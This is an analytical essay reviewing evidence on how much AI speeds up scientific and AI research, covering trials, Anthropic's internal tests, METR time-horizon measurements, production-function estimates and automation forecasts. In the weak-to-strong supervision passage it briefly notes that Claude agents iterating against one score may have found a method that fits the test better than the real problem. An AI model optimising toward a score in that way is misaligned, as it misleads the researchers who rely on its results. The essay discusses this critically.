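Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them.

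The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759). So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

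Other results tended to favour AI. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days earlier. The share of participants who reached each stage was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose to pool all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, but not established by this trial.

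Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to believe that it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. By contrast, the developers in METR's 2025 trial still believed after finishing that AI had sped them up. This difference may be because a dead cell culture is harder to overlook than 20 minutes lost to correcting an agent.

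### AI feedback on scientists' papers

A second trial, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), used 31,020 papers that working scientists had posted online before peer review in the first half of 2024. For a randomly chosen half of the papers, the research team e-mailed AI-written comments to the authors. The other authors received nothing. Over the next month, authors who received comments posted 12.55% more revised versions than those who did not.

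Few authors revise a paper in any given month, so this increase amounts to 0.005 revisions per paper, or one per 200 papers. That is about 78 extra revisions across the 15,542 papers that received comments. The effect on people who read the comments was probably larger, because the average includes authors who never opened the e-mail. But any e-mail about a paper might remind its author to update it. Wang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, partly because authors who received comments also used slightly more AI in their later writing. However, an e-mail from an AI tool could have encouraged that too, even if the comments were useless.

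Revision takes time, so AI feedback may slow an author down while improving the paper. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1% of participants in pilots at two computer science conferences found AI feedback helpful. Of the theory-paper authors, 35.4% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. A trial that only timed the work would count those hours as a slowdown, even if the fixes kept authors from publishing a faulty proof.

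### The materials study that MIT disowned

For a few months, a study of materials scientists seemed to provide much stronger evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. In the paper, teams using an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers supposedly produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and generated 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

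The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, took their doubts about the research to MIT. In May 2025, the university announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the findings. It asked the website hosting the paper to withdraw it. The author had left MIT by then.

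MIT cited student privacy and did not publish the details of its review, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the numbers come from real observations. The 44% figure therefore gives no basis for even a discounted estimate of, say, 20%. Acemoglu and Autor spoke publicly because the paper was still influencing projections about AI and science, and they advised against relying on its findings at all.

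### Smaller studies of researchers

Several smaller studies rely on people's memories. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) reports that climate scientists who wrote an assessment with AI all put their speedup at 2x or more. Just over half put it at 2x to 3x, and 31% put it above 10x. These percentages fit a group of 13, in which 31% is four people. The scientists may have worked on different parts of the report, but such a wide range also suggests that they understood the question differently. They estimated that a comparable task would take from 100 to more than 200 hours without AI.

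*Dr. Claw* (2026) evaluates a research tool with seven doctoral researchers. The tool logged their working times as they used it, but the times without AI came from their memory of tasks done within the past month. The study also excludes the time models take to run. If an experiment takes four hours to set up and 20 hours to compute, a tool that halves the setup time would appear to double the researcher's speed, though the result would arrive after 22 hours instead of 24.

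*AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) compares economics papers that disclose the use of AI with other papers by the same economist. Those that disclose it credit 0.548 more research assistants, against an average of about 0.8, even though AI can now do much of an assistant's coding and data cleaning. The comparison gives no sign that AI has replaced assistants on these papers. It also can't show that AI creates work for them, because economists may use both on their largest projects, and those who carefully disclose AI use may also carefully credit assistants.

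### Claude against people at Anthropic

Head-to-head tests show much larger gains. Anthropic's June 2026 essay describes a test the company runs with each model release. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

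These are speedups of the code, so dividing 52 by 4 does not show that Claude makes a researcher 13 times as productive. One can roughly estimate the time a person would need to reach 52 by treating the improvement as a series of fourfold steps. Two steps make the code 16 times as fast and three make it 64 times as fast, so 52 is a little less than three steps. If each step took as long as the first, the total would be about 11 to 23 hours. Later improvements are usually harder to find, so the true figure could be much higher, and some people might never reach 52.

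Anthropic warns against expecting real training to become 52 times faster, since the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code that trains large models. Still, the rise from 3 to 52 times on the same test is strong evidence that Claude became much better at this kind of work within a year.

The second test used an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%. If the gap ran from 60% to 80% accuracy, for instance, the researchers' result would correspond to 64.6% accuracy and the agents' to 79.4%.

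The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power. Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. This advantage is fair in one sense, because a company can run many agents at once more easily than it can hire people. But the test did not measure how the researchers would have done with the same number of hours.

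The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed all the experiments, which makes this a more impressive result than faster code. However, people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, possibly because hundreds of hours of trial and error against one score can produce a method that suits the test better than it suits the underlying problem.

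### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's third comparison tested whether Claude could make the small decisions that steer an investigation. Anthropic searched real coding sessions from early 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and found 129. It showed Claude only the work up to each of those moments and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher or the AI had the better idea. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's idea in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

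Anthropic had chosen moments when the person's decision left room for improvement, so it repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well. The models won only about 20% of the time in this second test. This is some evidence that the judge did not simply prefer suggestions from another Claude model, though it could still favour them somewhat.

Claude's chance of beating a researcher on an ordinary decision depends on how often researchers choose badly, so neither percentage gives that chance by itself. If one decision in ten is poor and the rest are good, Claude would win 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24% of the time. It would win half the time only if researchers chose badly on more than two thirds of their decisions. Real decisions do not divide so neatly into good and bad, but the calculation shows why the 64% figure is misleading on its own.

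Claude's suggestions could still be useful to a researcher who can tell when to follow them. A suggestion takes a minute to read and might save an afternoon by preventing a bad detour. But the researchers in the 129 sessions presumably thought they were making good decisions, and Anthropic's test does not show whether the suggestions would have changed their minds.

### METR's November 2026 evaluations

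METR's best-known measure of AI systems also starts from human performance. METR times people on a set of tasks, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. A system with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and someone has to check which ones, so the horizon does not mean that the system saves its user 12 hours.

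On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR had already found that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what its existing tasks could measure. The update adds much longer tasks, but timing experts on them is expensive. If 50 tasks each took an expert 40 hours, one attempt at each would cost $300,000 in total at the $150 an hour METR paid in its 2025 trial.

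Human working time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A steady doubling of the time horizon therefore need not mean steady progress in ability, because extending it from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

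Research also involves judgment, which a program can't easily score. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. The contest can be scored by training time, but people have to rate the arguments, and they may disagree.

In another judgment task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to assess. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The same article states that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design could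 pass METR's bar without being one its staff would use. The models had evidently improved but were not yet doing this part of METR's work. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends for such tasks to remain difficult to establish. This could leave a one-sided picture of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Automatic checking makes tests cheaper and training easier, so there will tend to be more tests of what AI does best.

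### Tests on real research tasks

Evaluations based on actual work give less impressive results. Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Her colleague Owen concludes from early evidence on another new test that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). An employee might still save hours by correcting a model's draft that fell short.

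OpenAI has likewise reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates this gap using the models' time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time. For the same models, the horizon implied by benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as the one Google found.

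These ratios are rough. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capabilities instead of using METR's measurements of those models. Critics also say that some of the tasks employees gave to AI may have been impossible, which would make the internal horizons too short. Still, only a very large error would remove a 33-fold gap, and some gap is to be expected because benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a colleague's request may leave out necessary information.

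### Beating a person and speeding up a team

A head-to-head test covers only part of the work a research team has to do. Somebody chooses the problem, prepares the materials and decides what counts as success before the test begins. The test usually ends with a score, before anyone has checked whether the result holds elsewhere.

A hypothetical project takes a team 20 working days, six of which go to writing and running experiments. Agents that clearly outperform the team at this part cut the six days to half a day, a speedup of 12. The team then needs two extra days to check experiments it did not design. The project now takes 16.5 days, so the team's overall speedup is only about 1.2. If the agents' experiments are also better, the project gains value too, but the test score does not measure how much.

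Head-to-head tests can also make AI look less useful than it is, because they compare an AI system working alone with a person working alone, whereas a team can combine the two. An agent that does a job worse than a researcher may still be worth using if it works overnight and the researcher can fix the result in an hour. Test scores can also make AI look more useful than it is. In biology, the best models outperform experts on some tests. Hong and colleagues gave their beginners models chosen for their high scores on biology tests, but the beginners were not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks.

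How much a team gains also depends on whether anyone is waiting for the task. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem, and in about two hours it found the single setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days. The time saved helped everyone whose training job was crashing. Saving two days on a chart for a meeting the following week would not have made the meeting happen any sooner.

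## From faster coding to faster AI research

The overall gain for a team, or for a whole AI company, depends on the work that AI leaves to people. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code in the spring of 2026 as before 2025, and contributed more than 45 times as much by the summer. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. These three factors can be estimated only roughly for AI research, but they show why the figure for progress is so much smaller than the figure for code.

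### From eight times the code to a research speedup

In July 2026, Kwa estimated how much more research Anthropic's staff could do with eight times the code. He used a production function, a formula that economists use to calculate total output from the amounts of different inputs. The simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas, is

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values that the people he asked found reasonable. He also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If the amount of code increases eightfold and everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

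This is an estimate of serial labor acceleration, and it depends heavily on β. The estimate would be 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding and 4 if they spent two thirds. Kwa says he is substantially uncertain about β and uses one half for simplicity. He also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that AI does not speed up other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

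### How far code can stand in for other work

A researcher who can produce code quickly may run ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people substitute one kind of work for another. If the time needed to produce a unit of code falls by 1% relative to other work, the ratio of code to other work that people choose rises by σ%. At σ = 0, extra code is useless without more of the other work. When σ is high, either can easily replace the other. The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that σ is 1.

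Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa used a more general formula:

speedup = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

The new quantity, g, is how many times as much code a researcher writes per hour with AI as without it. Anthropic hasn't published g, but for each σ, Kwa could work out the g that would lead researchers to produce eight times as much code in total.

| Elasticity (σ) | Code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research speedup |
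|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The speedup barely changes because two effects almost cancel out. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so they can produce eight times the code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees many hours for everything else. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding. Some of the extra code then comes from longer hours, so coding itself has sped up less, but each gain in coding speed is worth more. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* puts the speedup within 3% of 2.83 for any σ from 0.5 to 2.

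The effects cancel at an eightfold increase in code by coincidence. They cancel best when code has increased by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and much less well for larger increases.

The eightfold increase also rules out σ = 0, which would mean that researchers need a fixed amount of code for each piece of other work. They could then at most double their output of both, even if coding took no time. Kwa doubts values below 0.5 because they would mean Anthropic's contributors now spend less than 17% of their time coding.

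### When a line is worth less than it used to be

These results assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Kwa relaxed this assumption by dividing coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that AI helps much less with high-stakes work. For example, if AI made low-stakes coding eight times as fast, high-stakes coding would be only twice as fast. The research speedup then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times for the mixes of code he considers plausible.

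Adjusting for wordiness lowers the estimated speedup further. Kwa's central estimate from the 2025 trial was that developers wrote 1.83 times as much code per pull request with AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, eight times as many lines amount to only 4.4 times as much code after this adjustment, and the speedup is between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa doubts that wordiness distorts the count by much more than a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and the newer models do not seem much wordier to him. This is reasonable, but he concedes that people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which could make it more bloated.

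The formula partly accounts for barely useful code, since each additional piece of code adds less value than the one before. But it overstates the gain if researchers keep coding when another hour of it is worth less than an hour of something else, whether because coding is fun or because the company encourages it. Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the speedup below 2, and he settles on about 2.5.

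Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who helped run the 2025 trial, finds a twofold speedup plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush reasons that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much useful code, which is a speedup of 1.6 under the Cobb-Douglas formula. Rush also thinks Kwa gives too little weight to which people Anthropic counts. Anthropic's average covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, even if nobody else wrote more.

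### The same calculation for 45 times the code

Kwa's post predates the 45-fold figure. The following results come from putting 45 into his formulas, and are not his own estimates.

| Elasticity (σ) | Code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 times | 4% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 45 times | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 23 times | 96% | 12.2 |

These three elasticities gave almost the same estimate at eight times the code, but at 45 times the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, so we can now conclude much less from counting lines.

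Anthropic could narrow the range by reporting how its researchers divide their time. If they still spend about half of it coding, σ is close to 1. But those figures would not show how much of the code is useful, which matters even more than it did in the spring. Rush's discounts would leave 15 times as much real code and a speedup of 3.9 at σ = 1. The speedup would fall below 2 only if more than 90% of the new total were padding or worthless. That share is high, but not absurd for engineers who contribute far more code than they can read.

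### From faster staff to faster progress

Making researchers faster does not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because they also need computing power to run experiments. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research gives a simple conversion:

research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here means serial labor acceleration (how many times faster staff work), and compute means the computing power available for experiments. If staff work four times as fast and compute stays the same, research moves about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55).

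Greenblatt then adjusts for the sources of AI progress. He attributes about two thirds of it to better algorithms, which this research produces, and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. The overall speedup is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. To double the pace of AI progress, the research would have to go 2.5 times as fast, which would require staff to work about 5.3 times as fast.

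Kwa uses the same exponents but gives 3.5 as the speedup needed for a doubling, because he asks when research itself would go twice as fast. 3.5^0.55 is about 2. He leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a labor exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies his formula to several estimates of the labor speedup.

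| Labor speedup | AI progress, exponent 0.3 | AI progress, exponent 0.55 | AI progress, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess in April 2026) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff poll) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 6.7 (45 times the code, σ = 1) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Needed to double AI progress | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

Converting labor speedups into AI progress speedups reduces the disagreement between estimates. Greenblatt's guess and the staff poll differ by a factor of 2.6 in labor, but only 1.5 in AI progress at his preferred exponent. The exponent affects the result about as much as the survey answers do, and there is even less evidence about it.

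Anthropic has suggested a much higher threshold, writing that doubling overall progress would take a productivity uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed, which implies an uplift of around 40-fold. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this if it refers to serial labor acceleration. In his formula, a 40-fold uplift would correspond to a labor exponent of about 0.25, only slightly outside the range he considers plausible. Anthropic hasn't published its reasoning, so it is hard to say whether it believes labor matters so little or doesn't take the poll's fourfold figure literally.

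The summer's code figures are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other statements. A 6.7-fold labor speedup would make research 2.8 times as fast at Greenblatt's preferred exponent, but the company wrote in August that it did not believe its research was going twice as fast. Either much of the new code is worth little, or labor contributes less to research speed than Greenblatt assumes, or Anthropic underestimates its own acceleration. The first seems most likely.

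All these figures describe the pace at one moment. Ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances, so a company whose staff stay twice as fast will not keep improving its algorithms at twice the old rate. But computing power is also growing, by Kwa's estimate threefold a year, which by itself multiplies the combined research input by about 1.6 each year.

### Review and computing power as bottlenecks

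Since people cannot closely review 45 times as much code, a company in this position has to let AI do most of the reviewing, accept code that nobody has read closely, or merge less.

In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt writes that AI-assisted code is generally sloppier and less well understood, but that this is often tolerable in AI R&D, where people tend to run experiments in fairly small, self-contained projects. Sloppy code matters less there than in a product that customers depend on. A mistake in a plotting script may waste an afternoon, but one in the code that trains the company's next large model could waste far more, so review probably remains a bottleneck for training code.

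Computing power is a harder limit to overcome. An agent can write the code for twenty experiments overnight, but if the company's chips can run only five, the other fifteen have to wait. Better labor can still save some compute. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt said earlier researchers would have progressed faster if they could have run each experiment without bugs as soon as they thought of it. He also said plentiful compute lets researchers get results despite imperfect code and badly chosen settings.

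The answer again depends on an elasticity, this time between labor and compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* explains that if this elasticity is below 1, fixed compute caps research output, however much labor the company has. The post's example uses an elasticity of about 0.83 and weights labor and compute equally. The other two columns use the same formula with different elasticities.

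| Labor, with compute fixed | Output at elasticity 1 | At 0.83 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 2 |

The three columns are close together at the speedups people report today, so it is hard to tell from current experience which is right. But they differ greatly for a company that has automated its researchers. At an elasticity of 0.5, such a company could never more than double its research output without more chips, while at 0.83 its research could speed up enormously before compute became the limit.

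Even with enough chips, research can be difficult to divide among many workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that methods of coordination have usually improved fast enough that research was limited more by a lack of inputs. If automation increased those inputs very quickly, coordination could become the constraint instead. The economic model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accounts for this with a penalty for working in parallel.

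### Coding first, then research taste

The forecasting group AI Futures Project has a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It first predicts when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It then predicts when AI will match the best human researchers in research taste, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from them.

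Faster coding mostly lets a company run experiments sooner. As coding gets faster, compute for experiments becomes more of a limit, and further gains in coding help less. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can speed up research even when compute is fixed. According to Greenblatt, the project's model requires a serial labor acceleration of about 8x to double AI progress. In his own formula, that would mean a labor exponent of about 0.44 instead of 0.55.

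The project's forecasts depend a good deal on how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. Its new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model did. In a comparison where the delay was five years, about two years came from early automation having a smaller effect in the new model. The old model had assumed larger speedups from interim AI systems and left out diminishing returns to research. Adding experiment compute to the model accounted for roughly another year, slower projected growth in compute and staff for one more, and changes to other estimates for the last.

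METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a simpler, related model, which assumes that people work only on the tasks AI cannot yet do. If AI automates half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor, and if it automates 90%, ten times as much. The model combines labor and compute in a Cobb-Douglas formula, so limited compute slows progress but never sets a fixed ceiling.

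### What the speedup would change in a forecast

A reliable measurement of the speedup could change forecasts considerably. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the AI Futures Project model, wrote that he would rather extrapolate the speedup in coding than METR's time horizons if the data existed. Suppose the gain from AI, meaning the speedup minus 1, doubles every six months. A company with a speedup of 1.5 has a gain of 0.5, and one with a speedup of 4 has a gain of 3. The first company is 2.6 doublings, or about 16 months, behind the second. Mistaking one speedup for the other would shift the forecast by the same amount, and by more if the gain grows more slowly.

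Greenblatt's conditional forecast moves even further. If he came to believe that Anthropic's serial labor acceleration was 4, his median estimate of the time until AI reaches parity with people in AI R&D would fall from five years to about 2.5. He says this is almost entirely because such a speedup would show that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and only slightly because it would lead to faster progress.

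Forecasters' actual changes have been smaller. In April 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI R&D would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%. The reason he discusses in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is how well AI does very large software engineering jobs whose results are easy to check. An agent can keep finding and correcting its own mistakes on such jobs, and AI companies can easily train models to do them. In August he still expected full automation only around 2030 or 2031. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

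Self-reports have had less influence because forecasters discount them. A forum post by Wunan quotes Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected in November 2025 that Anthropic's reported speedups were inflated. He noted that if they were accurate, even the most aggressive scenarios had underestimated progress. This mismatch could be a reason to doubt the scenarios as well as the reports. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the size of the fourfold figure because developers in METR's trial overestimated their gains and because the poll was informal and biased towards the heaviest AI users.

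### A sceptical argument

The gap between reports and measurements can be used to argue that AI research will not be automated soon:

1. People misjudge how much AI helps them, so the large gains they report may not be real.
2. Coding is only a small part of the work, and AI has not sped up the rest.
3. The rest requires judgment, which is hard to check automatically, so AI will be slow to improve at it.
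4. Automating AI research will therefore take a long time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are probably the best-known sceptics of rapid change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were nothing like a separate species. Narayanan defends the points about coding and judgment in a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He does not argue from surveys or trials, and he does not draw the conclusion about AI research.

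People misjudge their speed in both directions, which makes the speedup uncertain but doesn't show that it is small. Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their gains, while users in the web server experiment underestimated theirs. Other evidence of progress, such as the software jobs that changed Greenblatt's mind, doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own speed.

Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. Delivery includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. He estimates that building was about a third of the work and says AI is not shortening the other two parts. If building took no time and nothing else changed, people would be 1.5 times as fast. With the same share of coding and eight times as much code, Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula gives a speedup of 2 times, because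 in that formula extra code can substitute for some of the other work.

Which is closer depends on the work. A company that sells accounting software gains little from code its customers did not ask for. A researcher has no customers to support and may learn something from each additional experiment, if there is compute to run it, so one third may be too low for AI research. But someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and more code does not automatically improve those decisions.

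The argument about judgment is stronger. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks can take over those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan also argues that creativity is hard to train because it is hard to test.

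Greenblatt replies in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that much of AI research can be checked. A company can train its models on thousands of small research problems, such as reaching a given level of performance with less computing power. Partial progress on these problems is visible, unlike in much of mathematics, and separate improvements can usually be combined. He expects the resulting skill to transfer to larger research problems fairly well, though not perfectly. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objects that it takes much longer to tell whether a new way of thinking about a problem is useful. Patel's example is the discovery of scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power.

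Neither side has decisive evidence on this point yet. Narayanan's team is running a relevant test that gives agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem for which researchers have an unpublished solution. Those researchers then judge the results.

The conclusion about AI research is the weakest part of the argument. Narayanan grants that AI systems that improve their successors are achievable in the lab and might greatly increase speed and efficiency. He expects the reorganisation of work everywhere else to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power, but an AI company does not have to wait for factories or hospitals to change before it automates its own experiments. It would have to wait if better AI required experience that only those workplaces can provide. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises this possibility by asking whether advanced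 AI can be developed in an ivory tower.

Other sceptics object more directly to the code figures. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that AI writing more code suggests the technology is helpful, not that it has made a great leap. This fits fairly well with Kwa's and Greenblatt's calculations, in which eight times as much code speeds up AI progress by perhaps 40%.

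### The argument that the trials understate AI

People who expect rapid automation can attribute the same gap to flaws in the measurements. The 2025 trial tested tools that are now badly out of date. The repeat trial understated the gain because developers withheld the tasks that suited AI best and the heaviest users did not take part. Engineers at AI companies resemble those heavy users, so their speedup is probably close to what they report. On this view, AI research is already accelerating sharply and will soon be automated.

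The trial is dated. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that her forecasts of software engineering ability for all of 2026 seemed much too conservative within weeks. A slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore very weak evidence about AI companies today. But greater capability isn't a measure of how much faster people work, especially if they spend part of the time they save checking the output.

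METR agrees that the true speedup in its repeat trial was probably larger than the data suggest, but the data don't show how much larger. If the results of 1.04 and 1.22 are too low, the true speedup could be 1.5, which would support Greenblatt's guess, or 4, which would support Anthropic's staff. Without evidence of how much AI speeds up the people missing from the trial, their absence doesn't favor either estimate.

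The closest public evidence about such users comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had AI models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody could do that much in a day without AI, so by this measure some engineers have become much more productive, at least on some days. But Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently, and larger changes are not always more valuable.

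A large speedup is also weak evidence that automation is imminent. An engineer can become four times as fast while still making all the important decisions, and by Greenblatt's conversion a fourfold labor speedup makes AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Even if he accepted that speedup in full, his median for parity in AI R&D would still be 2.5 years away. The public record also showed no obvious surge in the most relevant kind of discovery by August 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no dramatic acceleration in published optimizations, though AI companies may not be publishing their best ones.

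## Evidence on the pace of progress inside AI companies

A company can keep a research discovery secret, but if it uses the discovery, its next models should be better. Outsiders can therefore look for an acceleration by comparing how fast the company's models improve with how fast they improved in an earlier period. They then have to ask how much of any change is due to AI, since more computing power, more staff or a good human idea could have had the same effect.

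Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year on some scale until 2025 and 30 points in 2026. Its rate of progress doubled, whatever its staff believe about their own speed. But if the company had also hired many researchers and would have gained 20 points in 2026 without any help from AI, then AI made progress only 1.5 times as fast. The company can measure the 30 points but has to guess the 20, much as a developer has to guess how long a task would have taken by hand.

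### Anthropic's threshold for a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to the summary of the version in force since July in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI R&D. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

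Anthropic doesn't have to show that AI was responsible, so the condition about cause is easy to meet. The condition about pace is stricter because Anthropic has to compare its progress with its fastest earlier rate rather than its average, which means that recovering from a slow year does not count.

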